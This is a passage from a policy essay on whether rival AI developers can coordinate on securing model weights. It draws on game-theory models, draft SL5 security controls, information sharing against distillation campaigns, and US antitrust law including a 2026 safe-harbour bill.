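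These companies can make joint promises. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. Agreeing on details is harder. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* describes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, taking employees through three proposals for slowing AI development, and predicts that the company will find it difficult to get all the frontier developers to agree. Staff at AI companies had also addressed pacing AI research in a July 2026 statement. Slowing down, like strengthening security, is much easier for a company to accept if its rivals do it too.

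### Upgrading in matched stages

Developers that do not trust each other enough to take one large step could take several small ones. Suppose they divide the upgrade into five stages. Each stage costs 6 and lowers the chance of a successful theft by 6 percentage points, so all five together lower it from 40% to 10%. Neither developer starts a stage until both have finished the previous one.

A developer that makes the whole upgrade at once is worse off by 12 (76 instead of 64) if its rival has done nothing. If it has completed only the first stage, it is worse off by 2.4. When both complete every stage, their total costs fall as follows.

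| Stages both have completed | Chance of at least one theft | Total cost to each developer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 64.0 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 62.4 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 60.2 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 57.2 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 53.4 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 49.0 |

Each stage is worth more than the last, just as the second upgrade was worth more than the first. The temptation to cheat also shrinks, because a developer that skips a stage while its rival completes it saves about 2 at the first stage but only 0.6 at the final one.

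The 0.6 a developer gains by skipping the final stage can still undo the whole plan. If each developer expects the other to skip that stage, completing the fourth no longer leads to further gains, so both have reason to skip it too, and the same reasoning can spread to the earlier stages. A small penalty for skipping the final stage would prevent this if it exceeded 0.6. Developers would then complete the earlier stages as well, because skipping one would lose them the larger gains still to come.

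Real security does not improve this evenly. A half-finished isolated network may give little protection, so some stages would be large. The developers could start with the buildings, hardware and vetting, some of which outsiders can see, and introduce the daily restrictions together later. Those restrictions need closer checking, because a relaxed rule about who may use the weights is easier to hide than an unfinished building.

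### A small group that tips the rest

Some upgrades don't require an agreement among all the developers. In Heal and Kunreuther's analysis, a few parties that act together can lead all the rest to follow. With five equal developers, a developer that upgrades saves 3.9 if no other has upgraded, 5.8 if one has, 8.7 if two have, 13.1 if three have and 19.7 if all four have. How many developers need to act together depends on the price of the upgrade.

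| Cost of an upgrade | Smallest group that tips the others |
|---|---|
| 3.9 to 5.8 | One developer |
| 5.8 to 8.7 | Two |
| 8.7 to 13.1 | Three |
| 13.1 to 19.7 | Four |
| Above 19.7 | None |

If upgrading costs 12, no developer would upgrade alone. If three upgrade together, the fourth saves 13.1 by following and the fifth then saves 19.7, so both follow. The three would gain even if the others didn't upgrade, since each one's total cost would be about 86 instead of 92. They need a binding agreement only among themselves, and only until the others have upgraded, because after that each would lose more by dropping its protection than it would save.

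Heal and Kunreuther's result suggests starting with the companies that are easiest to persuade rather than waiting for the most reluctant. A developer that already plans to upgrade, or finds it cheap, can be one of the group. Anthropic's delay might help in this way if it produces security that rivals can observe and copy at moderate cost. Tipping cannot help with measures that cost more than 19.7 on this scale, where the prisoner's dilemma begins, and the strictest measures seem likely to cost more than that. Tipping also requires that an upgrade be worth more when others are secure. The numbers above assume that developers are equal and attempts are independent.

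### Would the developers keep their word?

At a cost of 30, both developers want the agreement, but each would like to break it. Repeated dealings may keep them from doing so. Suppose the costs and risks in the two-developer model recur every period, as they would with daily restrictions and a succession of new models. If one developer cheats, the other notices after k periods, and both then have weak security permanently.

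While the cheat goes unnoticed, it saves the cheater 3 a period (49 − 46). Afterwards, the cheater loses 15 a period (64 − 49). Later gains and losses count for less, so each period's amount has to be multiplied by a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, for every period of waiting. At a discount factor of 0.8, a loss of 15 next period counts as a loss of 12 now. Honesty pays if

3 × (1 + δ + … + δᵏ⁻¹) ≤ 15 × (δᵏ + δᵏ⁺¹ + …)

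Adding up the two series and dividing out what they have in common gives 3 × (1 − δᵏ) ≤ 15 × δᵏ, which simplifies to

δᵏ ≥ 1/6

If δ is 0.8 per period, 0.8⁸ is about 0.168, just above the required one sixth, and 0.8⁹ is about 0.134, so the other developer must notice the cheat within eight periods. For any cost c in the prisoner's dilemma range, from 27 to 45, the condition is δᵏ ≥ (c − 27)/18, so more expensive upgrades need much faster detection.

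| Cost of an upgrade | Longest delay in noticing a cheat, at δ = 0.8 | At δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8 periods | 17 periods |
| 35 | 3 periods | 7 periods |
| 40 | 1 period | 3 periods |

Developers in a close race may find this condition hard to satisfy, even though eight periods of three months are only two years, because they may care less about the future than ordinary companies do. Their discount factor also has to include the chance that the race is decided before the next period. A developer that would otherwise use 0.95 should use about 0.81 (0.95 × 0.85) if it thinks there is a 15% chance each period that someone builds a decisive model. If everyone expects the decisive model by a particular date, the threat of ending cooperation becomes weaker as that date approaches.

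The result is weaker still if a theft cannot be undone. The calculation assumes that each period brings a fresh risk, and that a cheater still has something to lose when the others find out. If a thief already has the most important model, the protection from cooperation is much less useful, so the cheater loses less than 15 a period when cooperation ends. Its honest rival cannot get the weights back. The lasting loss would also hurt the cheater, which gives it a reason to be careful, but it would bear only part of the total loss.

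Detection fast enough to deter a cheater may be too slow to protect anyone if deterrence fails. With one strong and one weak developer, the chance of at least one theft is 84% within three periods (1 − 0.54³), and a theft is almost certain by the eighth. If both are strong, the chance within three periods is 47%. These numbers are invented, but for any realistic risk the harm can come well before the detection deadline that the formula allows.

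Punishing one company's cheating this way also puts the public at greater risk, because the chance of a theft in each period rises from 0.19 to 0.64 when both developers abandon strong security. A fine, or exclusion from something the developers share, would be better because the honest developer could keep its strong security.

For the most dangerous models, checks would be most useful before training begins, when there are no new weights to steal. Each developer could agree not to start training its next major model until the others have evidence that its promised security is in place. Anthropic's postponement until January also puts security work before training, but Anthropic alone decides when that work is good enough.

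## What can rivals share or build together?

Developers cannot agree on which protections to have in place before training until someone has worked out what those protections are. Engineers need to do much of this work only once. If one developer designs a device that keeps model weights from leaving a data centre, a second can use the same design without making the first less secure. Sharing the design does not, however, spare each developer's own researchers the daily inconvenience of working with the device.

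### Which costs can sharing remove?

Developers can easily share designs, standards, tested components and warnings about attackers. For example, RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, a public catalogue, recommends that developers monitor their computing facilities with cameras and access logs and keep the records for 90 days. Any developer can copy this recommendation for free, but it has to pay for its own cameras and the people who watch them. At the highest security levels, developers also have to work with slower experiments and restricted access to the weights every day, which is probably a much greater burden than cameras.

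In the two-developer model, an upgrade that costs 35 creates a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose part of the 35 pays for designing the upgrade and the rest is the daily burden. If an outside body designs the upgrade and shares it for free, each developer bears only the daily burden.

| Design cost | Daily burden | What each developer does once the design is free |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | Upgrades whatever its rival does |
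| 12 | 23 | Upgrades if its rival does |
| 5 | 30 | Holds back whatever its rival does |

If n developers split a design cost of d equally and each also bears a daily burden of r, each developer's total burden is d/n + r. Adding partners reduces d/n, but the total never falls below r. Sharing can therefore end a prisoner's dilemma only if design makes up enough of the total. This is plausible for secure hardware, but much less so for the daily restrictions of SL5, whose main burden is lost research time.

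Someone also has to do the design work. One good design is enough for every developer, as in Hirshleifer's best-shot case, where experiments found the most free riding. Each developer has some reason to wait for another to go first, or to keep its own solution private. A nonprofit that works for all of them is one way to avoid this problem.

### The SL5 Task Force

The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, does this work for SL5, the highest security level. It is a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit. The institute's page on the project, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, predicts that without such an effort, SL5 will probably arrive only after AI can automate AI research. The task force wants American developers to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. The draft standard gives the figure as six months.

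The draft by Thiergart and colleagues describes a small core team that leads about 100 technical participants, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and companies that run data centres. Their working groups cover machines, networks, software, supply chains and staff. A separate group of security executives advises on strategy and obstacles. The task force also plans to build prototypes and to propose joint research with government agencies.

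The people thanked in the March 2026 draft include OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO), Anthropic's deputy CISO, a former CISO at Google DeepMind and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency. The list, which was unfinished, included four people from Anthropic and nobody from Meta or SpaceXAI. Taking part does not imply endorsement, and the draft is not binding on anyone.

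Thiergart and colleagues based their SL5 draft on a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the American standards agency. They kept the catalogue's wording and added stricter settings where SL5 needs them. After an update in June, the draft covered 43 controls in ten families. A developer that already follows the catalogue can see what it would have to add, and its suppliers and auditors know the vocabulary.

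The six-month target explains why the draft starts with buildings, hardware and staff, which take much longer to prepare. Even a well-prepared developer would have to decide early, because if it waited until a dangerous model was finished, the weights could spend six months under weaker protection. Preparation also makes conditional commitments more believable, since a promise to adopt SL5 when rivals do is hard to believe from a company that would need five years to keep it.

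### Three controls from the draft

One control limits how fast data can leave an enclave, the restricted part of the network that holds the weights. This slows a thief even if nobody has noticed the break-in. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 2 terabytes. A thief could copy it in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If hardware capped outgoing data at 1 megabit per second, the same copy would take about 185 days. These speeds are illustrative, because the draft lets each developer set its own limit.

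The cap works only if the model's useful output is much smaller than its weights. One megabit per second is roughly 20,000 English words a second, enough for about 400 AI agents writing 50 words a second each, but a frontier developer may want to run many more. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave, and moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave. A developer that plans for this when it lays out its network avoids rebuilding it later.

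Another proposed control is an AI chip that can lock out the host computer it works alongside, decrypt data only internally, and encrypt it again before it leaves the chip. Without these protections, an attacker who takes over the host may be able to read the weights in the chip's memory. Nvidia's Blackwell chips provide some of this protection, but their memory isolation relies on a protected area in the host's processor, and commercial chips are not designed to stop physical attacks.

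Developers have to request such features early. They gain more here from acting together than from swapping documents, because a chipmaker has more reason to pay for a feature that several large customers want. Once the feature is in the chip, every buyer can use it, including developers that never joined the task force.

Staff vetting is the third example. Employees would fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one the American government uses for security clearances. The company would repeat the screening every 18 months for the least sensitive jobs and every 13 months for the most sensitive. Only people in the top tier could enter protected rooms without an escort, so a developer that started vetting only when it decided to adopt SL5 might have too few people to run its data centre. The drafters are unsure whether private vetting without government help can be good enough against the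 strongest states.

The table adds a fourth control, screening outside data for hidden attacks on the model. Nobody can yet reliably detect such attacks by sophisticated adversaries, so detection is a good subject for joint research.

| Control | What developers can share | What each still has to bear |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on outgoing data | The design and testing of the device | Less output, and more work inside the enclave |
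| Chips that lock out the host | Requirements, test methods and joint requests to chipmakers | The price of new chips, and the work of adapting software to them |
| Staff vetting | Forms, tiers and criteria | Repeated checks, escorts, and rules on travel and contacts |
| Screening of outside data | Detection research and examples of attacks | Delays, and staff to review suspicious data |

### Shared parts and shared flaws

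If two developers use the same component, a flaw in it exposes both. This matters less for theft when their models are equally capable, because stealing the second adds little to what the attacker gains from the first. Suppose each developer has a 10% chance of losing its model. If their systems differ and attempts succeed independently, the chance of at least one theft is 19%. If both rely on the same component, so that both thefts succeed or both fail, the chance is 10%, although a successful attacker gets both models.

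However, a shared component is also a better target, because breaking it gives an attacker access to both developers. If the extra effort it attracted raised attackers' chance of success above 19%, the advantage of sharing would disappear. Sabotage is a stronger reason for developers to use different components, because an attacker who tampers with every leading model at once leaves customers with no clean one to switch to.

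Developers can follow a common standard without using identical parts. For connections between buildings, Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices in a row, made by different companies. If an attacker has a 10% chance of defeating each device and the two have no flaw in common, the chance of defeating both is 1%.

### Sharing warnings about attackers

Warnings cost even less to share than designs. In the two-developer model, suppose that both developers are weak and the attacker tries one and then the other. If the first attempt fails, the target warns its rival, which cuts the second attempt's chance of success from 40% to 20%. The chance of at least one theft falls from 0.64 to 0.52 (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2), which saves each developer 12. The first upgrade in that model saved 18 but cost much more. The warning helps only if the target notices the failed attempt and reports it quickly.

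Other industries have shared information about attacks for decades. American banks set up a national centre for this in 1999, and hospitals and other health organisations have one too. A member that is attacked reports technical details, such as the internet address behind the attack or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. The centre's analysts check the report and can remove the member's name before sending the report to the other members, often in a form that their security software can use automatically. A colour label shows how widely recipients may share it.

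The nearest equivalent among AI developers is the Frontier Model Forum. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and all of them signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement covers weaknesses in models, threats, and dangerous capabilities. The weaknesses include ways around a model's safeguards and tampering with its training data. A summary on NIST's website defines the threats as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them. According to Meserole's written testimony (2026), the Forum has also put more than $10 million into AI security research and evaluations.

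Just Security points out that the agreement does not include SpaceXAI or any startup or smaller company. An attacker can therefore use a method that all six members already know about against developers outside the agreement. The agreement also doesn't seem to cover how well each member protects its own weights. It can make theft harder, but it does not give developers the evidence about their rivals that would resolve an assurance game.

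Removing a company's name from a report hides little when only six companies could have sent it, so a developer that reports a break-in may be revealing its own failure to its closest competitors. The banks do not have this problem because their centre has thousands of members. In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) calls for clearer protections to encourage companies to share, and recommends learning from cybersecurity, where the exchange of such information is more mature.

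### The distillation campaigns

The response to distillation in 2026 shows how far sharing among developers has gone. Google and OpenAI both disclosed distillation of their models on 12 February. Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so many accounts may have looked like ordinary heavy users. Anthropic called for rapid, coordinated action by industry and governments.

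Pooled records would make such campaigns easier to spot. Suppose each of three developers investigates any customer that sends more than 500 suspicious requests. A copier that sends 300 to each stays below every threshold, although the total is 900. Just Security lists details that could help connect the accounts, including traffic sources, account behavior, and hashed prompts. A hash is a short code computed from a text, so two companies can compare hashes to discover that they received the same prompt without showing it to each other.

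On 4 June Meserole told a House subcommittee that the Forum's members had been cautious even about discussing ways to spot the copiers, and had not yet talked about countermeasures. His remarks appear in the hearing transcript, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026). He blamed concerns about competition law, but according to Just Security, commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also have limited cooperation.

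Companies had exchanged some information before the hearing. *Frontier Model Forum*, an online article for businesses, describes a joint operation that three members began on 6 April to share intelligence about Chinese distillation. The article is thin evidence, but it is compatible with the testimony if the three companies shared signs of copying without discussing how to respond.

Since June, the government has done more in public than the developers have together. In September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory on the campaigns. It names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused, and recommends countermeasures. It describes copying from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, so the campaigns had also reached a leading developer outside the Forum, Grok's owner SpaceXAI.

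The agencies could compile an account covering all four companies, but they published it about seven months after the February disclosures. That is slow against copiers who, according to the advisory, spread their requests over several providers and automatically switch routes when one is blocked.

Threats of punishment have not obviously led to action. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported in the summer that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said sanctions and trade restrictions would be "on the table". In mid-November, Hansen (2026) was still urging the government to restrict the Chinese developers and Congress to pass a bill against model theft, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. Apparently, neither had happened by then. There is also no public sign that the Forum's members have agreed on countermeasures.

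Better sharing would help to find the copiers, but stopping them takes stricter identity checks and limits on outputs, which put off some honest customers. If only one developer imposes these measures, copiers can move to a rival with a similar model, just as attackers look for the weakest target. According to Just Security, access to any one of several comparable models could be enough for distillation. A joint limit on early access might work better, but every participant would lose sales while it lasted.

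### A parallel upgrade in encryption

On 5 December 2026, the rivals Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced the same security upgrade in a joint statement. They reported that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government and were withholding their methods. Both companies had planned to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption, which rests on different mathematics, several years later, but they brought the move forward to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, called such a joint statement rare.

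Much of the shared work was already complete. NIST had published post-quantum standards, and the newly found weaknesses do not affect them, so the companies did not have to negotiate over what counted as an upgrade. On 2 December, the government also called for a faster transition. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), issued the same day with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare and Oracle, supported that call, so no company had to worry that it alone was reacting to the news.

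Each company had also found weaknesses itself. This matters because a developer might reasonably doubt a rival's warning that it should spend heavily on security. The companies added that American firms are not the only ones doing such research, which suggests they expect others to make similar discoveries.

The switch to new encryption is also unusually easy to sustain. A company has to find and replace every use of the old kind, which is a large job, but most of the burden ends once that is done. Researchers can use the new encryption without leaving their phones outside or waiting for a second person. A company therefore has little to gain by quietly going back to the old kind. It also gets much of the benefit whatever its rivals do, because the upgrade protects its own communications and its customers' data.

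In the two-developer model, this looks like an upgrade that costs less than 18, which each developer would make alone. The statement fits this reading because neither company made its promise depend on the other's. The announcement may still have helped by putting pressure on other companies and giving the two developers a public deadline. It went further than the open letter of August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that in that letter both companies joined more than 100 others in calling for collective action to protect the networks of hospitals, water plants and other organisations.

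Anthropic and OpenAI also wrote that they had tightened security around their most capable models, but they gave no standard, security level or list of measures for this. Outsiders will be able to check part of the encryption promise in 2027, because anyone who connects to a public server can see which kinds of encryption it accepts. Outsiders have no comparable way to check who can access the weights.

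## Does competition law allow rivals to coordinate on security?

Anthropic and OpenAI took little legal risk when they announced the same encryption upgrade, because each company was free to make that promise alone. A pact that bound rivals to raise their security would be different, because American competition law, usually called antitrust law, restricts agreements between competitors. Developers often give this law as a reason for not working together. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law*, reports that OpenAI wanted Congress to clarify whether a coordinated slowdown could break the law. Whether a pact is legal depends largely on what the rivals agree to do.

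### Illegal in itself, or judged by its effects

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal in themselves ("per se"), such as deals between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or cut output. In these cases, a plaintiff only has to prove that the deal existed, and the companies may not defend it by arguing that it had benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", examining the market and weighing the harm to competition against any benefit to it, such as a better or cheaper product.

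Public safety is a weak defence under either approach. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court refused to weigh this argument, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and only Congress could make an exception. A developer would do better to argue that customers want security and to show that the agreement makes it easier to provide, since that counts as a benefit to competition.

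Losing an antitrust lawsuit can be very expensive because private plaintiffs can recover three times their loss. Suppose 20 million people pay for AI subscriptions and an illegal agreement makes each subscription worth $1 a month less. Subscribers lose $240 million a year, so the award for one year would be $720 million, and a court can hold any one of the companies liable for all of it. Even a small chance of such an award matters. In the two-developer model, an upgrade that costs 30 leaves each developer 15 better off if both make it, so an expected legal cost above 15 would stop them from agreeing.

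Developers already face a lawsuit over alleged coordination. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that four subscribers sued the companies in a California federal court on 18 September, on behalf of paying users nationwide. They allege that the companies agreed, largely on 12 September, to slow AI development. On that day Amodei published an essay urging cooperation on a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him. The plaintiffs accept that each company may decide on its own to slow down.

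Publicly supporting an essay seems far from making a deal, but the case is a warning about conditional commitments. Rivals can form an illegal agreement without signing anything. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Department of Justice, has taken action against companies just for inviting rivals to collude on prices. A published promise to add protections if rivals do is much less suspicious than such an invitation. But Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors also includes delaying development, which would worry a lawyer more.

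### Five joint actions, from safest to riskiest

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists ways for developers to work together, from sharing incident reports to pausing development. Its main legal concerns are limits on output, price fixing, dividing up markets and sharing commercially sensitive information. Applied to security, these concerns suggest the following ranking, which is rough because no court has ruled on any of the five actions among AI developers.

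| Joint action | How a court would probably treat it | What would make it riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing data about attacks | Lawful in most cases | Including prices, costs or product plans |
| Writing a common standard | Judge it by its effects, usually favourably | Keeping outsiders away, or favouring members' own technology |
| Buying secure hardware together | Judge it by its effects | Using joint buying power to force down suppliers' prices |
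| Agreeing a minimum security level | Judge it by its effects, with an uncertain result | Punishing or boycotting companies that fall short |
| Agreeing to delay a model until security is ready | Possibly illegal in itself | Setting release dates, or delaying longer than security requires |

Joint requests to chipmakers are legally safer than joint purchases. Several developers can tell Nvidia which security features they want and then negotiate separately. If they bought together, they would learn much about each other's costs, because chips are a large part of what a developer spends.

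An agreement on a minimum security level is harder to classify under competition law because the required controls affect research speed. Developers would call controls that slow everyone equally fair because they preserve each company's relative position, but a plaintiff could call them an agreement among rivals to compete less intensely. The developers would answer that the agreement sets only the controls and leaves each company free to move as fast as it can within them. An agreement written that way would be much easier to defend.

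Just Security warns that a joint limit on who gets early access to new models could resemble an output restraint and so be illegal in itself. A joint delay restricts output more directly. A developer avoids this problem by delaying alone, as Anthropic did when it postponed pretraining.

### What the government did for cybersecurity

American companies had similar fears about sharing information on hackers. In April 2014 the Department of Justice and the FTC issued a joint statement after finding that lawyers were advising some companies against sharing threat information, especially with competitors. The agencies stated that antitrust is not, and should not be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". This is easy to accept because a hacker's internet address doesn't reveal what a company will charge.

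The statement could not stop private plaintiffs or states from suing, and some companies remained nervous. In December 2015, Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which lets private organisations exchange certain information about cyber threats, or help each other, for cybersecurity purposes without violating antitrust law. According to Just Security, the act may not have changed much about what was legal, but it made companies far more certain.

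The act was still in force in early December 2026. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reported on 8 December that the act would expire on Friday the 11th unless Congress acted, and that it had already lapsed several times in two years. A House bill to fund the government until 19 March would extend it again. Banks, utilities and other industries want an extension through 2035, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Senator Rand Paul has been the main obstacle to a long renewal. He insists on adding a provision about speech, according to *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (Roll Call, 2026). Paul is due to lose the chair of the responsible committee next year.

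While the act is in force, it probably covers much of what developers would tell each other about someone breaking into their servers. It less clearly covers information about distillation through accounts that look like those of ordinary customers. It does not cover agreements about how secure each company should be.

Companies now have less general guidance on working with competitors. In December 2024 the FTC and the Department of Justice withdrew guidelines from 2000 that explained how they judged such collaborations. In February 2026 the two agencies together opened an inquiry into new guidance, and the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, complained that the withdrawal had left millions of businesses "in the dark". The public comment period ended in late May, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ, FTC Must Update Antitrust Guidelines to Uphold Sherman Act* (2026). The agencies do not seem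 to have published a replacement yet.

### The bill of July 2026

On 23 July 2026, senators and representatives from both parties introduced a bill modelled partly on the 2015 act. It is S. 5105 in the Senate, where Adam Schiff and Jim Banks sponsor it, and H.R. 9914 in the House, where Bob Latta and George Whitesides do. The text of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would create a safe harbour, a legal rule that shields defined conduct from liability, for work on six risks:

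- theft, distillation, development or weaponisation of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or by an entity one of them controls, in a way that seriously threatens national security
- AI that substantially helps someone to make or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- a large loss of people's ability to monitor, control or shut down an AI system
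- AI that improves itself, or helps other AI to improve, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these harms
- AI that is vulnerable to unauthorised access, if the access creates a substantial risk of such harms or benefits one of the four countries

The bill's definition of unauthorised access includes copying weights, systematically querying a model to distil it, and tampering through backdoors or manipulated training data. Theft by an ordinary criminal or an American competitor would count only if it created a substantial risk of one of the harms the bill lists.

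The bill would protect companies that exchange information or assistance about a covered risk, including software, hardware, data and staff. It would also protect agreements to delay or otherwise limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI to reduce a covered risk. Before such a delay or limit, companies would have to send the Department of Justice a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction, but they would not need to wait for approval. The sponsors' summary, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* from Senator Adam Schiff's office, describes advance notice as necessary for any coordinated action, but the bill requires it only for delays and limits.

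A company that relied on the safe harbour could still end up in court. It would have to prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. A purpose is exclusive if no more than an insubstantial part of the action served another purpose. This test could be hard to meet for security measures, because keeping weights from a foreign state also protects a company's investment in them. A plaintiff would look for internal messages in which executives discussed the agreement as a way to preserve their lead.

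A company that received information or help would also need internal controls to limit its use for other purposes. The protection for exchanging information does not cover price fixing, dividing markets, monopolising, boycotting, or sharing prices or costs. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop conduct that violates antitrust law if the companies failed to prove their case. The court could also stop a good-faith agreement if the Attorney General showed that it was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. For example, a joint delay might increase those risks overall if it let a dangerous foreign competitor catch up.

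The 2015 act is a good precedent for the bill's provisions on information and assistance. It did not protect joint delays, so the bill's protection for them goes well beyond the act and needs its own justification.

Congress had not passed the bill by early December. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) records its introduction in the Senate, and there is no public sign of committee action in either chamber since. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year, but negotiators apparently dropped it. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

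### Would the bill cover a pact on minimum security?

It would cover some versions of such a pact and probably not others. A promise by each developer to reach SL4 by a certain date is more than an exchange of information or assistance, so the first protection does not clearly apply. The second applies only to agreements that work by delaying or limiting AI, and vetting staff or shielding a building does neither.

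Whether the bill protects a pact could therefore depend on the pact's wording. If developers agreed not to train their next major models until each had reached SL4, they would be limiting training, which the bill explicitly covers. A rule that only a few employees may use the weights might also qualify as a limit on use. Oddly, the bill would protect a delay, the riskiest of the five actions under present law, more clearly than a promise to install better controls. Congress could fix this by adding agreements to adopt security measures to the bill's list.

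The bill would help more in an assurance game, where developers may only need to exchange evidence about their security. It would probably protect that exchange, because a model's vulnerability to theft is one of the covered risks. It would not protect developers who share what the upgrades cost, though each might want its rival's figures to judge whether that rival will follow through. An independent body could collect those figures and publish only averages.

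If developers face a prisoner's dilemma, their agreement also needs a penalty for breaking it. They could exclude a violator from shared designs or warnings, but a court might call that a boycott. Requiring the violator to pay into a fund for security research would carry less legal risk, although the bill does not clearly protect an agreement to impose that penalty either.

### Do developers need a new law?

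Many antitrust specialists think developers can already do most of this coordination. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected views from a panel of experts in November, most of whom opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. The question they answered was about slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities, which is the hardest case for developers. Experts who oppose an exemption there could still take a more relaxed view of sharing attack data.

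Companies can also ask the antitrust agencies about a specific plan. The Department of Justice issues business review letters, which state whether it currently intends to challenge a proposal, and the FTC gives advisory opinions. According to Just Security, these often take months, which is too slow when several companies have just discovered an attack. That delay is not a serious obstacle to agreeing on a minimum security level that takes years to reach. But a letter would not bind private plaintiffs, who could still sue for triple damages.

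Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* that a state government can allow AI companies to coordinate on safety without breaking federal antitrust law. The Supreme Court has long exempted private conduct that a state clearly authorises and actively supervises. To supervise the companies, a state would need officials who could judge whether the agreed security measures were reasonable, and few states are likely to have such officials.

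Rivalry may be a bigger obstacle than the law. Developers have an interest in blaming antitrust law, since it sounds better than admitting they do not want to help a competitor. Even people who advised the bill's sponsors accept, in a Just Security article, that the law is not the only obstacle. Altman wrote in September that the companies need not wait for an exemption to begin work on shared safety requirements, whereas Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Six rivals also signed an agreement to share information through the Frontier Model Forum without a new law.

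Even so, the legal fear is probably real. A company lawyer who forbids a conversation bears none of the losses from a later theft but may be blamed for a lawsuit, so the lawyer has reason to be cautious when the rules are vague. A safe harbour would remove this obstacle and show which companies had been using it as an excuse. It would not reduce the daily burden of strong security or the temptation to leave that burden to others.

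Others fear that companies would misuse the protection. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. One member of the Chamber's panel pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption.

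Small companies have particular reason to worry about a minimum security level. If meeting it costs $300 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.6% of it on security, while one with $1 billion would spend 30%. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration made a similar complaint about a broad exemption for slowing development. The danger is smaller if the level applies only to models clearly ahead of anything people can download, and if newcomers can use the shared designs or rent space in a secure data centre. It grows if the large developers persuade chipmakers or cloud companies not to deal with anyone outside the pact.

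Just Security considers abuse highly unlikely because of the bill's safeguards. The burden of proof is a strong safeguard once a case reaches court, but someone must first suspect the agreement and sue. The bill would keep the notices to the Department of Justice secret, so customers and small competitors might never learn of a joint delay. A short public summary, without technical details that would help an attacker, would greatly weaken the cartel objection.

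Most of this hostility is toward joint slowdowns. In April the administration itself promised to help companies coordinate against distillation. Congress might therefore find it easier to pass only the protection for information and assistance. That would settle whether companies can legally share warnings, and probably whether they can show rivals evidence of their security, but an agreed delay would remain as legally risky as it is now.

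### European law

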